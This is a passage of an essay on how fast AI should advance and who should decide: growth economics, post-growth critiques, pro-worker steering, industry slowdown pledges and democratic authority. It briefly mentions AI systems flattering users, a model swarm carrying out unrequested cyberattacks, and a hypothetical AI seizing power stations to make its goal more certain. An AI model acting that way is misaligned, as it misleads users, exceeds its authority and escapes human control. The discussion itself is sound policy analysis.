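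Nardo was right that firms adopt technology slowly, but based the estimate on rough comparisons with how long people spend at university and how often they change jobs. Nardo also underestimated what better models add. Later models can do work that GPT-3.5 couldn't do, however long firms had to adapt to it. Better models can also be easier to adopt because they need less supervision.

In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), the economist Michael Strain argues that the answer depends on three things. The first is the goal, which could be the most output, rapid income growth without a jump in poverty or long-term unemployment, or perhaps the best possible result if things go badly. The second is how much the living standards of future generations matter. The third is how fast the technology is improving, since faster progress brings more instability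 and makes it harder for laid-off workers to find jobs.

Whether AI should speed up or slow down growth can depend entirely on who decides. Many people in the American Rust Belt, the industrial region that lost much of its manufacturing, would probably have preferred slower productivity growth in recent decades. But almost everyone alive today is better off because earlier generations didn't stop the spread of electricity and mass production. The people harmed by a fast transition often die before most of its benefits arrive.

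Strain favours productivity growth as high as 5% or 6% a year, compared with about 3% at the peak of the 1990s internet boom. At those rates, output per worker would double every 12 to 14 years. He argues that rich countries can absorb the disruption because they now have social safety nets and much better access to education than Britain had in the 18th century. He doesn't estimate the cost of the disruption, and he acknowledges that his favourable view of how the United States handled the information age is controversial.

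Strain's argument is much more convincing if productivity grows by 5% a year than if it grows by 30%. Existing unemployment insurance is designed on the assumption that most people will find another job fairly soon, and schools need more than a decade to educate a child. At 30% a year, productivity would rise more than 20-fold between a child's first day of school and their last, and nobody could know at the start which skills would still be useful at the end.

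## Whether growth is the right goal

Economists who want AI to spread slowly still mostly count extra output as a benefit, which they weigh against risk and disruption. Other critics don't think a rich country should aim for output at all. If they are right, a policy could be bad even if it brought 5% growth with no disaster and no unemployment.

### Enough instead of more

Post-growth is the view that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within ecological limits and stop treating GDP growth as a goal. Its best-known picture is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a ring between two circles. The inner circle marks the minimum people need of things such as health care and education, and the outer one marks how much damage the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can take. An economy between the circles meets everyone's basic needs without exceeding those natural limits.

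*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. O'Neill and colleagues think alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, can't succeed in an economy that is badly aligned with human wellbeing. Companies competing for profit and market share have reasons to neglect safety, and they may build AI that pursues endless growth as its own goal. A superintelligent AI with that goal could treat people as a resource to use up.

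One alternative to maximising output is "satisficing", which means meeting several thresholds at once. Exceeding one threshold doesn't make up for missing another. Suppose a government wants at least 95% of people to have good health care and emissions of no more than two tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. Plan A raises output by 20% and gives 99% of people good care, but emissions are six tonnes per person. Plan B raises output by only 5%, but gives 96% of people good care and keeps emissions to 1.9 tonnes. A government that maximised output would choose A, while one that satisficed would choose B, even if A tripled output.

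A government often has no policy available that meets every threshold. O'Neill and colleagues say that humanity is already beyond seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. In their illustrative scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality, and it reduces pollution from fertiliser but increases water use. To judge whether that outcome is acceptable, a government would have to decide how much equality to give up for how much health, which is the kind of trade-off that satisficing was supposed to avoid. Post-growth economists are trying to find out which thresholds can be met together. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) describes using economic models to search for policies that meet all the thresholds, rather than those that produce the highest GDP.

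O'Neill and colleagues also propose resource caps, such as a limit on the energy that data centres may use. The main reason is the rebound effect. When a company needs less energy to make a product, it can charge less, so people buy more and total energy use may rise. Under a cap, total energy use can't rise above the limit, however efficient companies become.

But AI could still become more capable under a cap on energy. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of the best AI hardware doubles about every 23 months. If that continued for ten years, data centres could do nearly 40 times as much computing with the same electricity, before counting any improvement in software. The cap would therefore help the climate much more than it would improve safety.

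O'Neill and colleagues propose reducing the race between companies by turning the leading AI developers into not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership, or by moving the work to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. They would also give the public more say, for instance through citizens' assemblies. An international laboratory could end the race among its members. Not-for-profit status protects against it much less. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and still joined the race.

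### Output and environmental damage

Post-growth arguments depend heavily on the premise that environmental damage rises with output. Most growth economists reply that output can grow without a matching rise in damage, which they call decoupling. Decoupling is relative if damage grows more slowly than output, and absolute if damage falls while output rises.

The evidence on whether economies can grow while cutting emissions fast enough is mixed. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, Parrique criticises a think tank's finding that countries with 92% of the world economy have decoupled growth from carbon emissions, because it doesn't show whether emissions are falling fast enough. He also disputes some of the success stories. The think tank lists Ireland as a consistent success, but researchers at three Irish universities found that its emissions were about the same in 2023 as in 1995. That is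 a poor record for a country that needs to get close to zero, but Ireland's economy grew far larger over the same period, which suggests that output can rise without emissions rising too.

Parrique's better argument is about how fast carbon efficiency can improve. He and a co-author calculated that the European Union could grow by 2% a year and still meet its 2030 climate target only if its carbon efficiency improved two to four times as fast as before. If efficiency improved at the pace of the 2010s, the EU would have to shrink its GDP by 2% a year to meet the target.

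The same arithmetic shows how much harder explosive growth would make the problem. To halve emissions in ten years, an economy has to cut emissions per dollar of output by the following amounts.

| Annual growth | Annual cut in emissions per dollar |
|---|---|
| −2% | 4.8% |
| 0% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 28% |

Whether the economy grows or shrinks by 2% matters, but much less than whether growth becomes explosive. A cut of 28% a year may be easier than it sounds. After ten years of 30% growth, the economy would be almost 14 times its original size, so most of its power stations and factories would be new, and companies could have built them clean from the start.

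Other kinds of damage would be harder to avoid. Parrique notes that Romania's use of materials rose by 88% between 1992 and 2021, even as emissions within its borders fell steeply. Waste heat also limits how much energy the world can use. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, and 25 years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by about 700. If energy use rose in proportion and all of it came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth several times as strongly as greenhouse gases do now. Explosive growth on Earth would therefore have to stop within a few decades, or the economy would have to use far less energy per dollar of output.

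The Cambridge economist Jonathan Aldred objects that slower growth would leave companies and governments with less money to invest in clean technology. Parrique replies that the extra money helps only if most of it goes into clean projects, and that France spends far more on roads than on cycling. Both points are reasonable, but a government could avoid having to settle the dispute by capping emissions directly and accepting whatever growth was possible under the cap. O'Neill and colleagues want such caps, and many growth economists favour a cap or a tax on carbon. A government with a strict cap has little environmental reason to care about GDP.

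### Income, wellbeing and poor countries

O'Neill and colleagues' second premise is that extra income doesn't significantly improve wellbeing once people have met their needs. On the logarithmic view, each doubling of income improves wellbeing by the same amount. The two views are hard to tell apart in ordinary times because incomes double so slowly. At 30% growth, incomes could double nine times in 25 years, and whether that growth was worth having would depend heavily on which view is right.

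The post-growth view is close to Jones's more cautious assumption that wellbeing has a ceiling. Under that assumption, longer lives are worth much more than extra wealth. Someone who accepts the post-growth premise about income can therefore still want AI to speed up medical research as much as possible.

Post-growth economists criticize growth in rich countries but accept that poor countries need to produce more. Growth economists reply that the two are hard to separate, because poor countries have usually grown by selling to rich ones. If Europe and America capped their use of materials, Zambia, which earns most of its export income from copper, could lose customers. A post-growth policy would need to compensate such countries, and voters in an economy that had stopped growing might be less willing to pay.

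But AI-led growth could hurt the same countries. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the AI industry already relies on minerals and low-paid data work from poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones keep most of the value. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) does not oppose growth, but warns that AI could reverse half a century of gains in developing countries. AI tends to save labour and raw materials, which are what those countries mostly sell.

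### Whether AI would inherit the goal

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that building advanced AI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. This is the paper's most original premise but also its weakest, because no company trains its models to raise GDP. Developers train them to predict text, give answers that people rate highly, and complete tasks that a computer can check. A model could pick up a dangerous goal from any of these, but nothing about the training would make that goal economic growth in particular.

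Commercial pressure does shape AI in smaller ways. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, and companies have a reason to tolerate this because flattery keeps people coming back. This is good evidence that the profit motive affects how AI behaves, but much weaker evidence that abolishing the motive would make AI safe, because a government laboratory racing a foreign rival would also be in a hurry.

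O'Neill and colleagues think an AI that aimed to get humanity into the Doughnut would be less dangerous than one that aimed to maximise GDP. They are probably right, because the first AI could stop once it reached its goal. But thresholds don't remove the danger. An AI told to keep emissions below a limit might seize control of every power station to go from 99% to 99.9% sure that it had succeeded. A safer design would also limit what the AI can do, and O'Neill and colleagues recommend this when they favour tools that help people solve particular problems over agents that act by themselves.

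They are less cautious towards the end of the paper, where they suggest that advanced AI could understand people's needs better than today's institutions do and help replace markets with a form of democratic socialism. Citizens would vote on options the AI had drawn up. This would give whoever trained the AI great influence, and it requires that the alignment problem already be solved.

### Would humanity choose an explosion?

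*Against Explosive Growth*, a 2024 online essay, makes a different argument, in which growth is a symptom. It defines explosive growth as the economy doubling in a year or less, much faster than the usual threshold of 30% a year. The essay responds to Carl Shulman, who thinks such growth is likely, partly because people will want the wealth it brings.

The paper argues that if humanity paused, reflected for a long time on what it really values, and then built AI to serve those values, people would probably not choose explosive growth this century, for five reasons. They dislike sudden shocks. They want to earn their place in a community and to be needed by others. They prefer authentic things to simulations, they value wilderness, and most of them want to remain recognisably human. The paper concludes that if growth does explode, AI must be serving something else, such as profit, power or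 instant gratification. It considers that outcome a calamity, though not as bad as extinction.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether people really would refuse explosive growth. The author calls the essay a hot take and has only low to medium confidence in the five reasons, but is much more confident that people would not, on reflection, value profit or power for their own sake. That weaker claim doesn't support the conclusion, because people who didn't care about profit might still choose explosive growth to cure their children's diseases.

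One commenter objected that for an individual, explosive growth is a large pay rise. Someone who earns $100,000 and could earn $300,000 in two years would be unlikely to try to slow that down unless they saw a serious risk in it. The author replied that the same growth would also end work, and perhaps the favours and obligations that hold families and friendships together. People sometimes give up income to protect a way of life. The author suggests, without having studied it, that some Rust Belt residents do this when they decline to move to richer cities.

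Both can be right, because a person can accept a pay rise without wanting everyone to have one. Each villager might happily buy a machine to do the work their neighbours used to help with, and then miss living among people who needed one another. One villager refusing the machine would not preserve that way of life, so it would take a collective decision to do so. This is a good reason to let people decide such things together, though it doesn't show what they would decide.

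The essay also assumes that growth has to disrupt everyone's life. In principle, AI could build new industries in deserts or in space, while towns that wanted to stay the same could do so and still get better hospitals. The Amish already choose which technologies to accept, inside one of the richest countries in the world. People might well still disagree about growth after long reflection, because those with comfortable lives may want gentle change even if it delays a cure that someone dying of cancer needs now.

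Several of the five reasons also count more against sudden change than against wealth. At 5% annual growth, the economy would be about 37 times as large by 2100 as it is now, without explosive growth in any year.

### Replacing or assisting workers

A third group of critics think that the direction of technology matters more than its speed. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. The first gives instructions detailed enough for untrained people to do the job, so airlines no longer need to pay for training and skill. The second helps qualified mechanics diagnose difficult faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, a new field that is short of experts. All three raise productivity, but the first would probably cut mechanics' pay and the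 third would probably raise it.

Wages depend on how much output an additional worker adds, and that amount can fall even as average output per worker rises. In *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), a lecture published by the journal Le Grand Continent, Acemoglu illustrates this with a joke about a factory that employs one man and one dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog stops the man from touching the machines. If the machines become twice as good, output per worker doubles, but the factory has no reason to hire another man. Korinek calls progress "labour-using" if it raises wages and "labour-saving" if it lowers them.

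Acemoglu and his co-authors think that only technologies that create new tasks are sure to help workers. Such tasks have been very important, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. They also think that companies now automate too much, partly because they base the decision on wages, which can be higher than the real cost of a person's time.

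Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour in a job that a machine could do for $35, and could produce $25 an hour elsewhere. The machine saves the company $5 an hour, but the economy loses $10 an hour because a $35 machine frees up labour worth only $25. High wages therefore encourage companies to buy, and inventors to develop, machines that replace well-paid people even when this lowers total output. In a simple model by Stiglitz, the market similarly produces too much labour-saving technology and too much unemployment.

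This argument gets weaker as AI improves. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find in *Steering Technological Progress* that as machines make labour less valuable, the benefits of steering technology towards workers rise at first but eventually fall, and a government should then rely more on redistribution. If workers receive two thirds of all income, a technology that raises wages by 10% gives them an extra 6.7% of national income. If their share has fallen to 6%, the same rise gives them only 0.6%, and redistributing the revenue from a modest tax on all other income would give them far more. Steering should then aim increasingly at making people's lives better, whether or not it makes their work more valuable.

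It may already be hard to steer AI away from the work people enjoy. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying. In estimates from 2023, made after large language models arrived, this pattern had weakened or even reversed.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, the idea of steering AI gained broad support. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a three-paragraph statement organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The statement warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. It called for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", but not for a slowdown.

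More than 200 people signed the statement at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and included Tyler Cowen, who wants societies to maximise sustainable growth. Newsday (2026) reported that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The statement names no policy, which helps to explain why such different people agreed with it.

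John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. The economist Noah Smith refused to sign. In his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he argues that inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or assist them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but hiring and pay in radiology boomed. Smith adds that employment among young Americans is about where it was before ChatGPT, and asks who would do the steering.

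Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that economists can define the goal. Acemoglu and his co-authors don't count a tool as clearly good for workers if it lets less skilled people do expert work, because the experts may lose income. Gans points out that education does the same, and nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. He also thinks their nine proposed policies, which include stronger competition law and looser licensing rules, have little connection to any particular market failure.

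Acemoglu's best example of successful steering is renewable energy. In his account, generating electricity from renewables cost about 20 times as much as from fossil fuels around 2000, and is now cheaper thanks to subsidies, regulation and public pressure. But officials could know in advance that a solar panel would burn no coal, whereas they can't know whether a general-purpose AI model will help accountants or replace them, because the same model can do both.

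Governments can avoid some of this problem by paying for results instead of picking technologies. Public insurance covers 43% of American health spending, so the government could pay more for care in which nurses use AI to treat more conditions. Government payments have changed what hospitals buy in the past. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for electronic health records, adoption rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Resilience's *Beyond AI Futurism* (2025) describes a similar approach called "AI directionism", in which governments attach social and environmental goals to the public money that AI companies receive.

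### Protection before danger

Steering can also mean changing the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. For example, it would be better to have fast vaccine production and good air filters before cheap tools for designing viruses.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, and each year between them carries a 2% chance of catastrophe.

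| What changes | Years without a defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10% |
| Everything moves half as fast | 10 | 18% |
| Everything moves twice as fast | 2.5 | 5% |
| The defence arrives 4 years sooner | 1 | 2% |
| The danger arrives 4 years later | 1 | 2% |

In this example, slowing everything down makes people less safe, and speeding up the defence works just as well as delaying the danger. The example leaves out the risk of hurrying and assumes that people can tell the defensive technology from the dangerous one. An AI that finds flaws in software helps a bank repair its systems and a thief break into them, so the outcome may depend on who gets it first.

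### Steering without slowing

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, a 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues for steering AI without slowing its improvement or deployment. It imagines a doctor with an AI assistant. The doctor could spend more time with each patient, or managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens. The essay would therefore make companies pay for their energy use and pollution, tax and redistribute their profits, and enforce competition law strictly. Its example of a better path is Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower.

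This argument is convincing about the doctor but much less so about an AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, which would be dangerous whoever owned it. The proposed reforms would also take years to pass, and if AI improves quickly, slowing it might be the only way to finish them in time. The reforms would themselves affect AI's speed, since companies that had to pay more for electricity would probably train and run fewer models.

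Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest a tax reform that is a good test of whether the direction of growth can change without its speed changing. They say that American taxes fall much more heavily on companies that hire people than on those that buy software to replace them, and they would make the rates equal. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax, taxes add 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of software, and a reform sets both rates at 15%.

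| Option | Cost before tax | Cost to the company now | Cost after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | $100 | $125 | $115 |
| Worker with a $10 AI assistant | $110 | $135.50 | $126.50 |
| Expensive AI replacement | $110 | $115.50 | $126.50 |
| Cheap AI replacement | $20 | $21 | $23 |

Today the company would choose the expensive replacement over the worker, even though the replacement uses more resources to do the same job. After the reform, it would keep the worker. An AI assistant would also become a better buy, because the lower tax on the worker saves more than the higher tax on the assistant costs. The reform would slow the deployment of some AI, but it would slightly raise output by preventing automation that only saves tax. AI companies would lose some sales, so they might have a little less to spend on better models.

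The last row of the table shows the reform's limit. If AI can do the job for a fifth of the cost, the company will replace the worker under either tax system. To prevent that, a government would have to tax AI at several times its cost or ban it from the job, and the economy would lose a lot of output. In RAND's simulations, growth was between two and four percentage points a year lower where AI could only assist people. A government can therefore correct a bias towards replacing workers while barely slowing growth, but it would have to accept slower growth to keep people in jobs that AI does far more cheaply.

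## Whether the public or the companies should decide

Only a government could impose a tax on AI, a cap on data centres or a ban on automating certain jobs. But for now, a few American companies make most of the decisions that determine how fast AI improves. In the autumn of 2026, several of their leaders agreed that it was improving too fast.

### Who sets the pace now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises and report any incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how quickly they improve their models. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. An agreement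 among companies would need government help, partly because the law makes it difficult for companies to coordinate in some ways.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that carried out the unrequested cyberattacks could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models become that capable could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying dangerous AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also wants to give the public more time to deliberate.

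Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access and said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the plan was just another attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to suit the companies it is supposed to control.

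In November, Anthropic did some of what Sacks had asked. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

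The delay probably won't slow AI much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These views are compatible, because Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead even if the world gains only a few days. Research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and its rivals keep training.

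Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

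In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already said in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. The government already intervenes sometimes. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

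Coordination would make a slowdown more effective, but company executives could still run the slowdown. The argument that the public should decide needs further premises, and a person can accept some of them but not others.

### Being affected

The simplest argument for letting the public decide is that people should have a say in decisions that will transform their lives. Lazar and Pascal (2024) apply this principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, defining AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. They argue that AGI could disrupt economies and politics more than any earlier invention, and that a few people at a few companies are choosing to build it. Even a well-meaning board of directors can't represent everyone whose life would change.

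Lazar and Pascal therefore want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, instead of only setting safety rules for companies that have already decided to build it. Companies would then need permission and would have to wait while the public was undecided. Under ordinary safety rules, they can go ahead until somebody stops them. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

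But being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to take part in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer may change all their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. Johannes Himmelreich makes a related objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He doubts that AI in general needs the kind of legitimacy that people rightly demand of governments, and he points out that companies already operate under laws that elected legislatures passed.

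I think a narrower version of the premise still holds. The rejected men lose something they had no claim to, while a company that builds dangerous AI puts other people's lives at risk. If training a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be about eight million, and nobody could avoid the danger by refusing to use the model. Governments require a licence to run a nuclear reactor, which endangers far fewer people.

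Lost jobs are a harder case. Candle makers had no right to veto the light bulb, even though it ruined many of them, but they could look for other work and their neighbours mostly gained. If AI could do nearly every job, most people might lose their main source of income at once, and they would have a much stronger claim to a say. Under the narrower premise, the public has authority over extreme dangers and perhaps over full automation, but not over the sale of ordinary products such as a better spreadsheet.

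### Conflicts of interest

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Each of the three steps would benefit Anthropic, and the company could abandon any voluntary commitment that got in its way.

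Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work at a nearby desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the industry's investors paid evaluators as much as its own engineers, their independence would be doubtful too. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

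Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has really paused, which supports Karpf's argument. When Anthropic announced its delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody would probably blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could check more reliably, but only if the company couldn't remove them for reporting something it didn't like.

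Amodei responds to the general charge by arguing that competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages its rivals to race as well. Mowshowitz also thinks that even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, so copying them wouldn't be enough.

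Companies have a conflict of interest, so they shouldn't be the final judges of their own safety. Governments have conflicts too, so they wouldn't necessarily judge better. A president may want fast growth before an election, and a defence ministry may want better weapons. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. If a large company helps write the rules, smaller companies may not be able to afford to follow them.

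Public ownership wouldn't automatically solve this. A government that owned half of Anthropic would profit from the rapid progress it was supposed to restrain. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* supports public ownership but says it is close to pure fantasy to assume that state control would carry out the popular will. It notes that Donald Trump has also argued for the government to take large stakes in AI companies.

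Lifland accepts that giving the government power to block dangerous models has "many huge problems", but thinks it is still better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf. I agree, mainly because voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while most people have no such power over a chief executive. The worry about capture is a good reason to design public control carefully. For example, a government could charge every AI company a fee and hire the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator depended for a salary on the company being evaluated.

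### Buying a product

More than half of Americans had used generative AI by August 2025. A defender of the market could argue that these choices express what people want better than an election does, because people spend their own money and time, can change their minds at any time, and don't have to accept the majority's choice.

The economist Maximilian Kasy rejects this argument. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025), he argues that markets can't deal with AI's collective harms and benefits, because many of the effects fall on people who took no part in the purchase. An invented example shows how this could happen even if every customer were well informed. Suppose a million people subscribe to an AI service, and each gains $10 a month more than they pay. The company makes a profit of $5 on each subscription, so together they gain $15 million. Developing the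 service also causes $20 million of expected harm, spread evenly over 300 million people.

The harm comes to about seven cents per person, so subscribing makes sense for every customer. A customer who refused would lose $10 and still bear almost all of the seven cents. But the country as a whole loses $5 million a month, and 299 million of the people harmed never agreed to it. Customers subscribe because the service is worth its price to them, so their subscriptions are not evidence that the public accepts the harm.

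Property rights provide a different defence. Somebody who believes in free enterprise may think that if Anthropic owns its computers and pays its engineers, it needs no further permission to train a model. But property rights have never included a right to endanger the neighbours. Even Nozick, one of the best-known defenders of those rights, thought that people could forbid a dangerous activity if they compensated anyone the ban disadvantaged. AI companies also have a weaker claim to full ownership than most businesses because, as Kasy notes, they trained their models on essentially the whole internet, which other people wrote.

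Lawsuits can restrain companies in some cases where consumer choice doesn't. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, even if the public never votes on its plans. This works reasonably well for harms like a chatbot's bad medical advice, but it works badly when the damage is larger than the company's value, and not at all when the damage kills everyone who could sue.

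### Judgments of value

Kasy thinks people fight over AI mostly because they want different things from it, and much less because it fails to do what its owners intended. For example, employers can use AI to screen out applicants who might join a union. Even if the system works perfectly, the employer benefits at the applicants' expense. Making it more accurate wouldn't settle whether anyone should use it. In practice, the people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the "means of prediction", make that choice.

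The pace of AI involves the same kind of disagreement. Engineers may know the most about the annual risk of extinction, but in Jones's model richer people would want to stop sooner than poorer ones even if everyone agreed on the risk. An engineer who chose the date would be taking sides between richer and poorer people, which technical expertise doesn't entitle anyone to do.

Opponents can reply that, whoever has the authority to decide, voters are too ignorant to decide well. Most people know little about AI and have little reason to learn, because one vote almost never changes a result. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high.

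One argument for letting the public decide comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. Suppose 10,001 people judge independently between two options. If each has a 51% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 49% chance, it will be wrong just as often. The theorem is weak support for a quick vote on an unfamiliar technology, because each voter may be more likely to be wrong than right, and people who have all watched the same misleading video aren't judging independently.

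Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, bases her argument more on diversity. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argued that a large and varied group can often solve problems better than a few experts, because experts with similar training tend to share the same blind spots. AI developers are a good example of a group likely to share blind spots, because people who expect AI to do more good than harm are more likely to join a company that builds it, and those who lose that belief sometimes resign. Landemore's argument works best if the members of the varied group have time to hear evidence and question one another, which is one reason she favours assemblies chosen by lottery.

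The best objection to letting the public settle questions of fact is that experts know more. Voters can't determine by referendum how likely a model is to escape its developers' control. But experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Passengers let the pilot land the plane because pilots have landed millions of planes and the passengers have already chosen where to go. AI developers have no comparable record with advanced AI, and the public hasn't yet chosen what it wants from the technology.

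### Decisions that can't be reversed

Lazar and Pascal warn that if the public doesn't shape the pursuit of AGI now, it may never get another chance. Companies can correct many mistakes after customers complain, but they can't correct human extinction, and a public that has lost control of its institutions may not be able to regain it. The case for letting a company act first and answer for it later is therefore weaker when the result is more permanent.

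Irreversibility also makes majority rule more dangerous. People who lose an ordinary vote can hope to win the next one, which helps them accept the result. But a later vote might not be able to reverse a decision to build AGI. Suppose 60 people out of 100 own shares in AI companies and would gain $1,000 each from full automation, while the other 40 would lose $5,000 each. The majority would vote for it, even though the gains come to $60,000 and the losses to $200,000. A vote to stop could be unfair too, if healthy people chose a long pause and a minority who were already ill died waiting for new treatments.

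Leaving the matter to companies doesn't protect minorities, since a chief executive needs the agreement of neither the majority nor the minority. Constitutions can protect them better by putting some rights beyond the reach of a simple majority, requiring compensation for people who lose property, and requiring a supermajority for especially serious changes. For AI, a legislature might require a two-thirds majority to permit an irreversible step, but only a simple majority to impose or renew a temporary pause. This rule favours caution because a legislature can end a mistaken pause but can't reverse extinction. It still isn't neutral, since the pause can't be undone for people who die during it.

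### Goals, limits and means

These arguments don't give the public authority over everything an AI company does. Decisions about goals determine how much growth, safety and equality matter when they conflict. Decisions about limits determine how much danger a company may impose on others, or which uses are forbidden. Decisions about means are technical, such as how to train a model or which tests would reveal that it was deceiving its developers.

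The argument about values implies that the public should choose the goals. The arguments about being affected and about consent mostly support letting the public set limits on companies, because they concern harm to people outside the company. Conflicts of interest are a reason to have an independent body, which could be an expert agency, check that companies follow the rules. None of the arguments requires a public vote on how to train a model.

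The public could exercise this authority through elected representatives, as Lazar and Pascal accept. Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion. He opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, partly because participation takes time and money and can create new injustices. He would instead make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic. His objection to wider participation is a good argument against holding a public consultation about every new model, but it doesn't rule out having a parliament set the highest acceptable risk.

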